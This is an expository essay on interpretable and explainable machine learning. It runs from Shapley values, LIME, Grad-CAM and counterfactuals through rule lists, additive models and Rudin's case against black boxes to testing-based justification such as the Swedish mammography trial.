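The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings among its members when their contributions depend on each other. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to build an explanation method called SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the team and its output as the winnings.

The calculation starts from a baseline case and switches the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time. Suppose the baseline is a claimant with *a*, *b* and *c* all at 0, who scores 10. Switching on *a* first raises the score to 30, a gain of 20, and adding *b* raises it to 70, a gain of 40. In the opposite order, *b* adds 10 and *a* adds 50. Each input's credit is its average gain over the two orders, which is 35 for *a* and 25 for *b*. Age (*c*) never changes the score, so its credit is 0.

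For any number of inputs M, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with *i*) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only those inputs have the claimant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

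Lundberg and Lee considered every method that explains an output as a starting value plus one term per input. They showed that Shapley values are the only ones with all three of the following properties:

- Local accuracy: the terms add up to the model's actual output. Here, 10 + 35 + 25 + 0 = 70.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall.

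The equal-weight fit to the benefits network has the same slopes, 35 and 25, but lacks local accuracy because it predicts 62.5 for the flagged claimant, whose score is 70. LIME's usual weighting doesn't guarantee these properties either. Lundberg and Lee found a different weighting that recovers the Shapley values by forcing the fit to be exact at two points, the baseline and the case being explained. For the benefits network this gives 10 + 35a + 25b, which is exact for a claimant with neither feature and for the flagged claimant. But it gives 45 for a claimant who only reported late, whose true score is 30, so an attribution that adds up exactly for one person can still be a poor guide to how the network would score another.

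Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP averages the model's outputs over the values that the absent inputs could take. When every input is absent, this gives the average prediction, which is the starting point for the explanation. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 24 inputs have nearly 17 million subsets, so in practice the software estimates the SHAP values from a sample.

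### One decision with several correct attributions

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result applies once somebody has fixed what an absent input means. Different baselines give different credits for the same score of 70:

| Question about the flagged claimant | Late income report (a) | Second employer (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the score higher than for a claimant with neither feature? | 35 | 25 |
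| Why is it higher than average, if claimants are spread evenly over the four combinations? | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| Why is it higher than for a claimant who also reported late but has one employer? | 0 | 40 |
| How far would the score fall if only this fact changed? | 50 | 40 |

Every figure in the table is correct, and age gets zero in every row. In each of the first three rows, the credits add up to the difference between 70 and the score used for comparison. The figures in the last row add up to 90, more than the total score, because removing either feature also removes the 30 points for the combination.

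If the claimant is compared with a late reporter who has one employer, the decision is attributed entirely to *b*, although the network would not have flagged the claimant without the late report. An office might sensibly choose that baseline, for example because almost everybody in the district reports late. But a claimant told only that the second employer accounted for the whole decision could fairly object that the office does not investigate other people with two jobs. The attribution makes sense only if the office also states whom it compared the claimant with.

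LIME's results need a similar conversion before anyone can compare them with SHAP's. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out that LIME produces slopes, whereas SHAP produces contributions relative to a baseline. Multiplying a LIME slope by the difference between the person's value and a reference value puts the two on the same scale. Even then, they found on 13 real datasets that which method best reproduces a model's predictions depends on how closely the inputs are related.

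### Maps of an image

An image has so many pixels that altering them in combinations is slow. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead used the gradient, which measures how much an output would change if each input changed very slightly. Training already uses gradients to adjust a network's weights. Running the same calculation backwards once, from the score for a category such as "dog" to the image, gives a figure for every pixel. They ignored each figure's sign, took the largest value across the three colour channels, and displayed the result as a map.

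In the benefits network, the gradient for the flagged claimant is 50 for *a* and 40 for *b*. For a claimant with neither feature, it is 20 and 10, because h3 is inactive and a slight change would not activate it. A gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to one case, so it can miss a combination of features that matters a little further away.

Pixel-by-pixel maps are detailed, but several kinds look almost the same whichever category they are meant to explain. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" may highlight both animals. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by using a late layer of the network, whose units still correspond to places in the image but tend to respond to larger things, such as parts of an object. The layer contains many small grids, often 14 by 14, each recording how strongly one learned feature responds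 in each place.

Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to every cell in a grid and averages the results. That average, αₖ, is the weight of grid Aᵏ. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Software stretches the result over the photograph as a heat map. The "cat" map covers the cat, and the "dog" map covers the dog.

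Grad-CAM supports the case for explaining a model without changing it. An earlier method, CAM, produced similar maps but required a particular network design. Rebuilding a standard network to fit that design raised its top-guess error rate on ImageNet photographs from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM worked on the original network, so the error rate stayed at 30.4%, and its maps located the object slightly better by the top-guess measure.

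The maps are coarse, however, and they show where the evidence is without showing what it is. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that a heat map over a cat does not explain why the network classified the animal as a "tiger cat" in particular, so they combined the heat map with a more detailed pixel map that showed the stripes. The problem is harder for a radiologist, because a bright patch over part of a lung could mean the network responded to a tumour, a scar or a mark left by the scanner.

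### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that they would have got it with £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model, and a company such as Northpointe could provide the explanation without publishing its formula.

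Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data. It looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score they want, and d measures how far the data have moved. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

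The choice of distance function d matters as much here as the baseline does for SHAP. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their entrance test scores, earlier grade average and race. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the search returned a change that raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

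The fix was to divide each change by how much that input typically varies, and to add up the sizes of the changes instead of their squares, which favours changing only a few inputs. For the same student, the method then changed only the test score, from 18.3 to 34.9, which is a possible score.

The benefits claimant's case has two short counterfactuals. The score would have been 20 if the claimant had reported their income on time, and 30 if they had worked for only one employer. Either change would have brought the score below 50 and lifted the flag. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and both are useful here. The first offers recourse, meaning something a person could change about their situation to get a different decision, because the claimant can report on time next time. If they never had a second employer, they can use the other to identify which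 record to correct.

Wachter and colleagues had three aims for counterfactual explanations: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them how to get a different result in future. Giving grounds to contest is the most difficult, because a true statement about what would have changed a score doesn't show that the score was wrong.

Advice about the future is weaker because the search changes one input while holding the others fixed. A claimant who gave up a second job would also have less income, which might affect a real network's decision. The researchers accepted this limitation because it is very hard to model realistically how a person's circumstances affect one another. They also warned against relying on the method for images, where the smallest change that alters a network's answer is often invisible to people and so explains nothing to them.

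### Faults that explanations have exposed

Post-hoc explanations have a good record among developers, who can follow up a suspicion by changing the model and retesting it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

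The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject to see how much this mattered. The classifier labeled only 57.3% of them correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They also trained a version without many of the misleading words. It did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by their original test results would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

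People without training in machine learning could also use the explanations to repair the faulty classifier. Crowdworkers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, the researchers retrained the classifier without them, and other workers repeated the process on the new versions. When the researchers used LIME's method for choosing varied examples, three rounds removed about 200 words and took just under eleven minutes of work in total. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

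A more famous experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME highlight the parts of the images it had used:

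| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

This is weaker evidence than the newsgroup study because the researchers planted the fault and chose participants who knew about such faults. Some students might also have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. The newsgroup fault was already in a dataset that other researchers used, and new data confirmed that it was serious.

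Counterfactuals can also expose faults. For both Black students among Wachter and colleagues' five examples, the closest counterfactual raised the student's test score and changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that a model is free of discrimination, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. The researchers thought statistics on large numbers of decisions were a better way to find systematic bias, and ProPublica had used that approach on COMPAS.

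In these cases the explanation gave somebody a lead to investigate. A developer who follows a wrong lead loses some time, but can discover the mistake by removing the suspicious input and retraining the model. A claimant who receives a wrong explanation in a letter cannot run that test. The successes are therefore a good reason to give developers these tools, but a much weaker reason to rely on the same output to explain a decision to the person affected.

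### Language models as writers of explanations

Few doctors or claimants want a list of Shapley values, so researchers have started using language models to turn attributions into prose. MYCIN used templates to turn its rules into prose, but these could only print what a rule contained. A language model can omit some of the attributions or add plausible reasons that aren't among them.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether language models could copy explanations of consumer loan predictions and produce their own. They trained two models to predict default from 24 inputs: a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each prediction, they ranked the inputs by their contributions to the weighted sum for the logistic regression and by SHAP for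 XGBoost. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reproduce the rankings for 500 loans.

When the prompt included the ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a reference to missed payments in the past two months instead of the past two years. But the outputs only listed input names, so the experiment did not test whether a written explanation would correctly state whether an input had raised or lowered the risk.

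In the second test, the language models received the applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had defaulted, but no ranking. They had to name the four most important inputs, about as many reasons as a lender typically gives a refused applicant. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17% of the reference list on average.

| Average match with the model's top four inputs | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
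|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no examples | 21% | 23% | 10% |
| XGBoost, two worked examples | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| Logistic regression, no examples | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| Logistic regression, two worked examples | 52% | 42% | 18% |

Geng and colleagues suggest that, without a ranking, the language models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Such reasons can sound right to a loan officer but have little to do with the model that made the prediction. Part of the mismatch with the logistic regression may come from how the reference ranking was calculated. It multiplied each coefficient by the applicant's value, which in effect compared every applicant with a case where all inputs are zero.

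Stronger language models are now available, but one applicant's data and a single risk score do not contain enough information to work out how the credit model weighed its inputs. A language model might be able to calculate attributions itself if it could query the credit model repeatedly, but the study did not test this. Geng and colleagues concluded that lenders should calculate the attributions with a method such as SHAP and use language models only to present them.

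A clinical prototype shows how the roles of predicting and explaining can become mixed. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a diabetes prediction model, LIME, and a language model that looks up passages in a medical reference collection. In one mode, the language model rewrites the prediction and LIME's figures in plain language and adds medical context. In another, it makes its own prediction from the patient's data and explains that. A doctor can also ask it questions.

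In the experiment, the original model predicted correctly for about 75% of the test patients and the language model for about 71%, and their predictions agreed for 82%. Mannocci and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations were accurate or helped clinicians.

As a safeguard, the prototype shows the language model's own explanation only when its prediction matches the original model's. But the two models may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, so the doctor may read a sensible medical argument that played no part in the original prediction. The shared diagnosis may also be wrong. The most common result was that both models were correct, but the second most common was that both were wrong, and the prototype would still show the explanation in those cases.

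## The case for using only models people can read

Post-hoc explanation keeps the opaque model in place. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should usually replace it. The argument that Rudin (2018) made in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* has four steps:

1. If an explanation always matched the model, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version.
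2. If an explanation sometimes differs from the model, nobody can rely on it in a particular case.
3. For many high-stakes tasks, a readable model predicts equally well.
4. So anyone who wants to use an opaque model should have to show that no readable one will do.

The benefits office's four-row table is a perfect explanation in this sense, since it can replace the network. But Rudin defines an explanation as something meant to reproduce a whole model, so the claim about perfect explanations covers only that kind. A counterfactual isn't meant to do that, and it can be exactly true of one claimant while leaving most of the network undescribed.

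To support the claim about reliability, Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. Someone reading it cannot tell whether their own case is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that always matched the model's predictions could be wrong about how the model made them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in American data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions using race. A defendant would then read that the software flagged them for being Black, even though it had never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica fitted its own formula, which included race, to the COMPAS scores.

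One reply is that people often rely on partial summaries. Rudin agrees that many explanation tools produce useful summaries, but suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those terms fit the leads that LIME gave developers, who, unlike a claimant, could test them. The argument so far shows that reading the model itself is better than reading a summary of it, if both are possible. Whether an organisation should give up its opaque model depends on how much accuracy it would lose.

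### Short rule lists learned from data

Modern rule lists use if-then rules, as MYCIN did, but an algorithm finds the rules in past cases instead of specialists supplying them. People still choose the inputs and decide how much to penalise length. Learning the rules from data avoids the slow interviews that held expert systems back, but the learned rules, like MYCIN's, don't include an explanation of why they hold.

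The algorithm looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods choose the most promising condition at each step and never revise earlier choices, so they may use 200 conditions where five would be enough.

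*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list and proves that no other list beats it. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits them, so later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.005, and the best complete list so far has a total of 0.35 for error plus penalties. A partial list of four rules already has 0.02 in penalties. If those rules misclassify 34% of the training cases, the total can never fall below 0.36, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with them. The proof covers only lists made from the conditions the program was given, and only performance on the training data.

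Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County. They trained it on nine-tenths of the records and tested it on the rest, ten times over. With λ at 0.005, a new rule had to correct about 31 predictions among the 6,217 people in the training set. Seven of the ten rounds produced this list or a close variant:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge within two years.
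2. Otherwise, if they are 21 or 22 and have two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists were right for 66.5% of the test cases on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The results varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so this is a tie. More complex methods, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did no better. Predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time, because 46% of these people faced a new charge. The tie is at least as much evidence that reoffending is hard to predict as it is evidence that the rules are good.

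A defence lawyer can read this list and object that it flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a woman of the same age. This is easy to fix by leaving sex out of the inputs. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS produced a two-rule list with similar accuracy. It flags anyone with more than three prior offences, and anyone under 25 with two or three.

Like COMPAS, the list wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. People can still disagree about whether a court should count those records against them, but everyone can read the four lines of rules under debate.

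A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 items. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error, though an error matters only if the score uses that answer.

Decision trees are harder to optimise than rule lists because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that careful search matters mainly near the top of the tree. Their method chooses splits quickly, one at a time, near the bottom, and runs orders of magnitude faster than exact methods with negligible loss of performance.

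### Points scores and additive curves

Doctors and courts have used point-based scores for decades. An early example, the Burgess score of 1928, predicted whether people would violate parole. Anyone could read it, and it was plainly prejudiced, since it gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

An algorithm can now choose both the items in a scoring system and their points. RiskSLIM, one such program, considers whole numbers of points from −10 to 10 and penalizes each item given nonzero points. One of its scoring systems, printed in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, predicts arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, while a person of 40 or over loses a point. A total of two points means a risk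 of 73.1%, and one point means 50.0%. The whole-number restriction makes the best scoring system hard to find, and rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model tends to give inaccurate scores. Rudin mentions a collaborator who had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

Points scores handle quantities crudely, because everyone between two cut-offs gets the same number. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve instead and adds up the results, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

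risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

A reader can find each input on its graph and add up the values. The total is on the log-odds scale, where −2.2 means a 10% risk, 0 means 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, a very high fever adds about one point, which raises a patient's risk from 10% to 23%.

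The current version is Microsoft's explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam later chose for a trial model to screen welfare applications. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns. The program uses one input at a time to fit a small decision tree to the remaining errors, and cycles through the inputs many times. It adds up all the trees for each input to get that input's curve. It then looks for useful pairs of inputs and averages the curves from several runs on different samples of the data.

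Liyanage and Thayasivam tried to improve the method on a standard dataset for predicting income, but extensive tuning hardly changed its accuracy. When they also penalised the model for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women, sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, and accuracy again barely changed. Other inputs related to sex may have partly replaced it.

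### Pneumonia and asthma

An American hospital project from the mid-1990s shows how people can catch problems in a model by reading its curves. Researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

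Another program in the project learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

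The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining the network without the asthma input, but they decided not to use it because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive treatment, leading the network to rate them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that people could find and change.

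Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with additive models. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died, and had 46 inputs, ranging from age and medical history to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
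| Random forest | no | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of inputs | yes | 0.858 |

The differences are small. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the best additive model roughly equalled the neural network.

That model had 56 terms, each with its own graph, and the asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert could delete the graph, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. The expert would have to use medical judgement to decide how high to redraw the line, because the data contain little information about asthmatic patients who did not get intensive care.

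Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma pattern, so finding it again doesn't prove that a new reader would notice it. The other graphs are better evidence because they also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s researchers had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk by Caruana, adds that the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody knew, because the rule-learning program had not found a rule for it.

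Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught these patterns. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model that treated asthma as protective predicted their deaths more accurately. The slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the unedited model as correct for a health insurer, which needs to forecast deaths under the usual care. That model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose patients' care.

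SHAP might have shown that asthma made a negative contribution to the neural network's predictions, which would have raised the same suspicion. The additive model's advantage is that its graph is the calculation itself, so an expert who changes the graph knows exactly how every prediction will change.

### Why accurate simple models often exist

One success each in criminal justice and medicine could be luck. Rudin's general reason for expecting more is the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crime in conflicting ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

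{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. With θ at 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. Suppose one in every hundred models in a huge class is good. A random selection of 459 of them would then contain at least one good model with 99% probability. Simple models are not a random selection, so the argument also requires every complicated model to have a simple one that behaves much like it, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower version. If small changes in a model's behaviour also cause only small changes in its error, a good complicated model well inside the set will have a similar simple model that is good too.

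Nobody can check the whole argument in practice, because the guarantee concerns errors on all future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest treating similar accuracy across very different methods as an indirect sign. This pattern appeared in loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition, in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies from 69.7% to 73.8% for seven kinds of model on these data. A readable additive model scored highest, an eight-layer neural network got 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven end points got about 72%.

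*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why simple models often match complex ones on data about people. Whether someone repays a loan or reoffends depends partly on later events that no record contains. A complex model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new cases. An analyst who checks for this will switch to simpler models, and a larger share of those is close to the best. The paper reports this larger share on 19 datasets and proves it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

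The argument therefore applies best to tables of meaningful inputs with partly random outcomes. If a complicated process with no randomness determines the outcome, there may be very few good models, none of them simple. This also explains why a black box can be harder to explain than to replace. Its outputs are not random, so a simple explanation has to reproduce the whole function, while a simple model trained on real outcomes only has to capture their predictable part.

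A large Rashomon set can be a problem for the person being judged, because equally accurate models may disagree about them. A refused applicant can fairly ask why the bank chose the model that refused them. Rudin and colleagues see a large set as an opportunity, because an organisation can search it for a model that also meets other requirements, such as fairness.

Doing so requires a list of the models, which takes a lot of computing to produce. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a program that generates the trees in order, best first, so users do not have to wait for the full list. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present a program that produces an approximate list. It regularly recovers almost the whole set and cuts time and memory by orders of magnitude.

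### How people can misread a readable model

A reader can follow every step of a model and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a reader of the pneumonia model could easily conclude that asthma protects people. Caruana and colleagues warned against reading their graphs as evidence of causes, and said that retraining the model with a related input added or removed could change the graphs. Angelino and colleagues likewise said that their rule lists only predict and cannot guide policy.

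*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) makes the same criticism of readable models in general and proposes a remedy. An expert first draws a diagram of which variables affect which others. The program then fits one readable model for each variable that others affect, using all of that variable's direct causes as inputs. To predict what would happen if one input changed, the user follows its effects through the diagram instead of holding everything else fixed. The answers depend on the diagram being correct, which nobody can fully verify.

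Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. Anyone could look up the graph for a particular term, but nobody is likely to read them all, so the model barely meets the definition of interpretable.

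A readable model may still have opaque inputs. A tree that splits on ExternalRiskEstimate, one of the FICO inputs, bases part of its decision on a calculation made elsewhere. When there are many good models, a lender could choose one that hardly depends on that input. Scrambling it raised the error measure of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of the most accurate additive model by only 1%. Readability can also help people find badly recorded inputs. The pneumonia model's graph for heart rate looked odd, and Caruana and colleagues discovered that the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Hospitals had apparently coded every normal heart rate as zero.

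### The proposed rule and the profit in secrecy

Rudin considered a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers would have to look for such a model, and selling a black box when one existed could count as false advertising. She also offered a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce, because a company can report that comparison even though it can hardly prove that no interpretable model performs as well.

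Rudin expected commercial resistance, since a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell a four-line list that anyone can copy. She suggested paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She also admitted that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful work. Readable models also take more analysis and expertise, and many organisations have no staff who can build them.

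Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so a person who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. This argument is weaker for fraud detection, because a claimant who saw the benefits office's table could conceal a second employer to lower their score and make an investigation less likely.

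The demand that users of black boxes justify them rests partly on Rudin's experience. In 2018, after working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she reported that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Six years later, Rudin and colleagues called for readable models by default in many high-stakes decisions. Their exceptions include models that are never wrong, tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ on a scan, and cases where there is no practical way to build a readable model. For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples.

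Both rules allow a black box that is more accurate, so a hospital could keep a retinal scanner that catches more disease. But both depend on how the hospital measures performance. Correcting the asthma graph would probably make the pneumonia model look slightly worse on past patients, because those patients received the care that created the pattern. A regulator comparing only those test results could approve an opaque model that still rated asthmatic patients as safe to send home.

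## The case for relying on testing and justification instead of explanation

A regulator could have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma without reading any graphs, by testing the model for its intended use, which was helping hospitals decide whom to send home. Some doctors and philosophers think medical software should have to be shown to work for a particular task, whether or not anyone can explain it. Some lawyers doubt that explaining a model is enough because they also want institutions to justify the choices behind it, such as what it predicts and how high a score must be before anyone acts.

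### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Supporters of testing see no reason to hold software to a higher standard than drugs. Doctors used aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors trust such drugs because of experience and, where possible, randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance.

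They also point out that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that this was false. On this view, if a hospital rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can understand how it works, it will miss some patients' diagnoses as a result.

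A doctor might still want an explanation to judge whether the software is right about a particular patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who study medical AI, argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot give that assurance. Like Rudin, they objected that nobody can tell whether the explanation of a particular case is wrong. They recommended thorough testing instead, including on patients from other hospitals. They still saw a use for explanations, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit systems and catch flaws and biases.

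*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a black box. Testing has a similar gap, since a trial can show that a system catches 80% of cancers but not whether a particular woman's cancer is among the 20% it misses.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decision-makers, too, often cannot account for their own decisions, and worry that regulators are holding software to a standard no person meets. A judge justifies a sentence by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of the offence, and is not expected to describe the brain processes behind it. Zerilli and colleagues want software to offer reasons of that kind, so their argument supports simpler explanations as much as it supports doing without explanations.

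In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency. The second premise is easy to doubt, because if judges and doctors cannot account for their decisions, perhaps we should ask more of them too. A single model can also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, whereas a hundred doctors are unlikely to all make the same one.

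### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that testing can justify trust in an opaque system comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to screening with Transpara, a commercial neural network. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how Transpara sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. It also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

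*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results in The Lancet. The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening missed some of these cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
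|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant. It held across age groups, breast densities and invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

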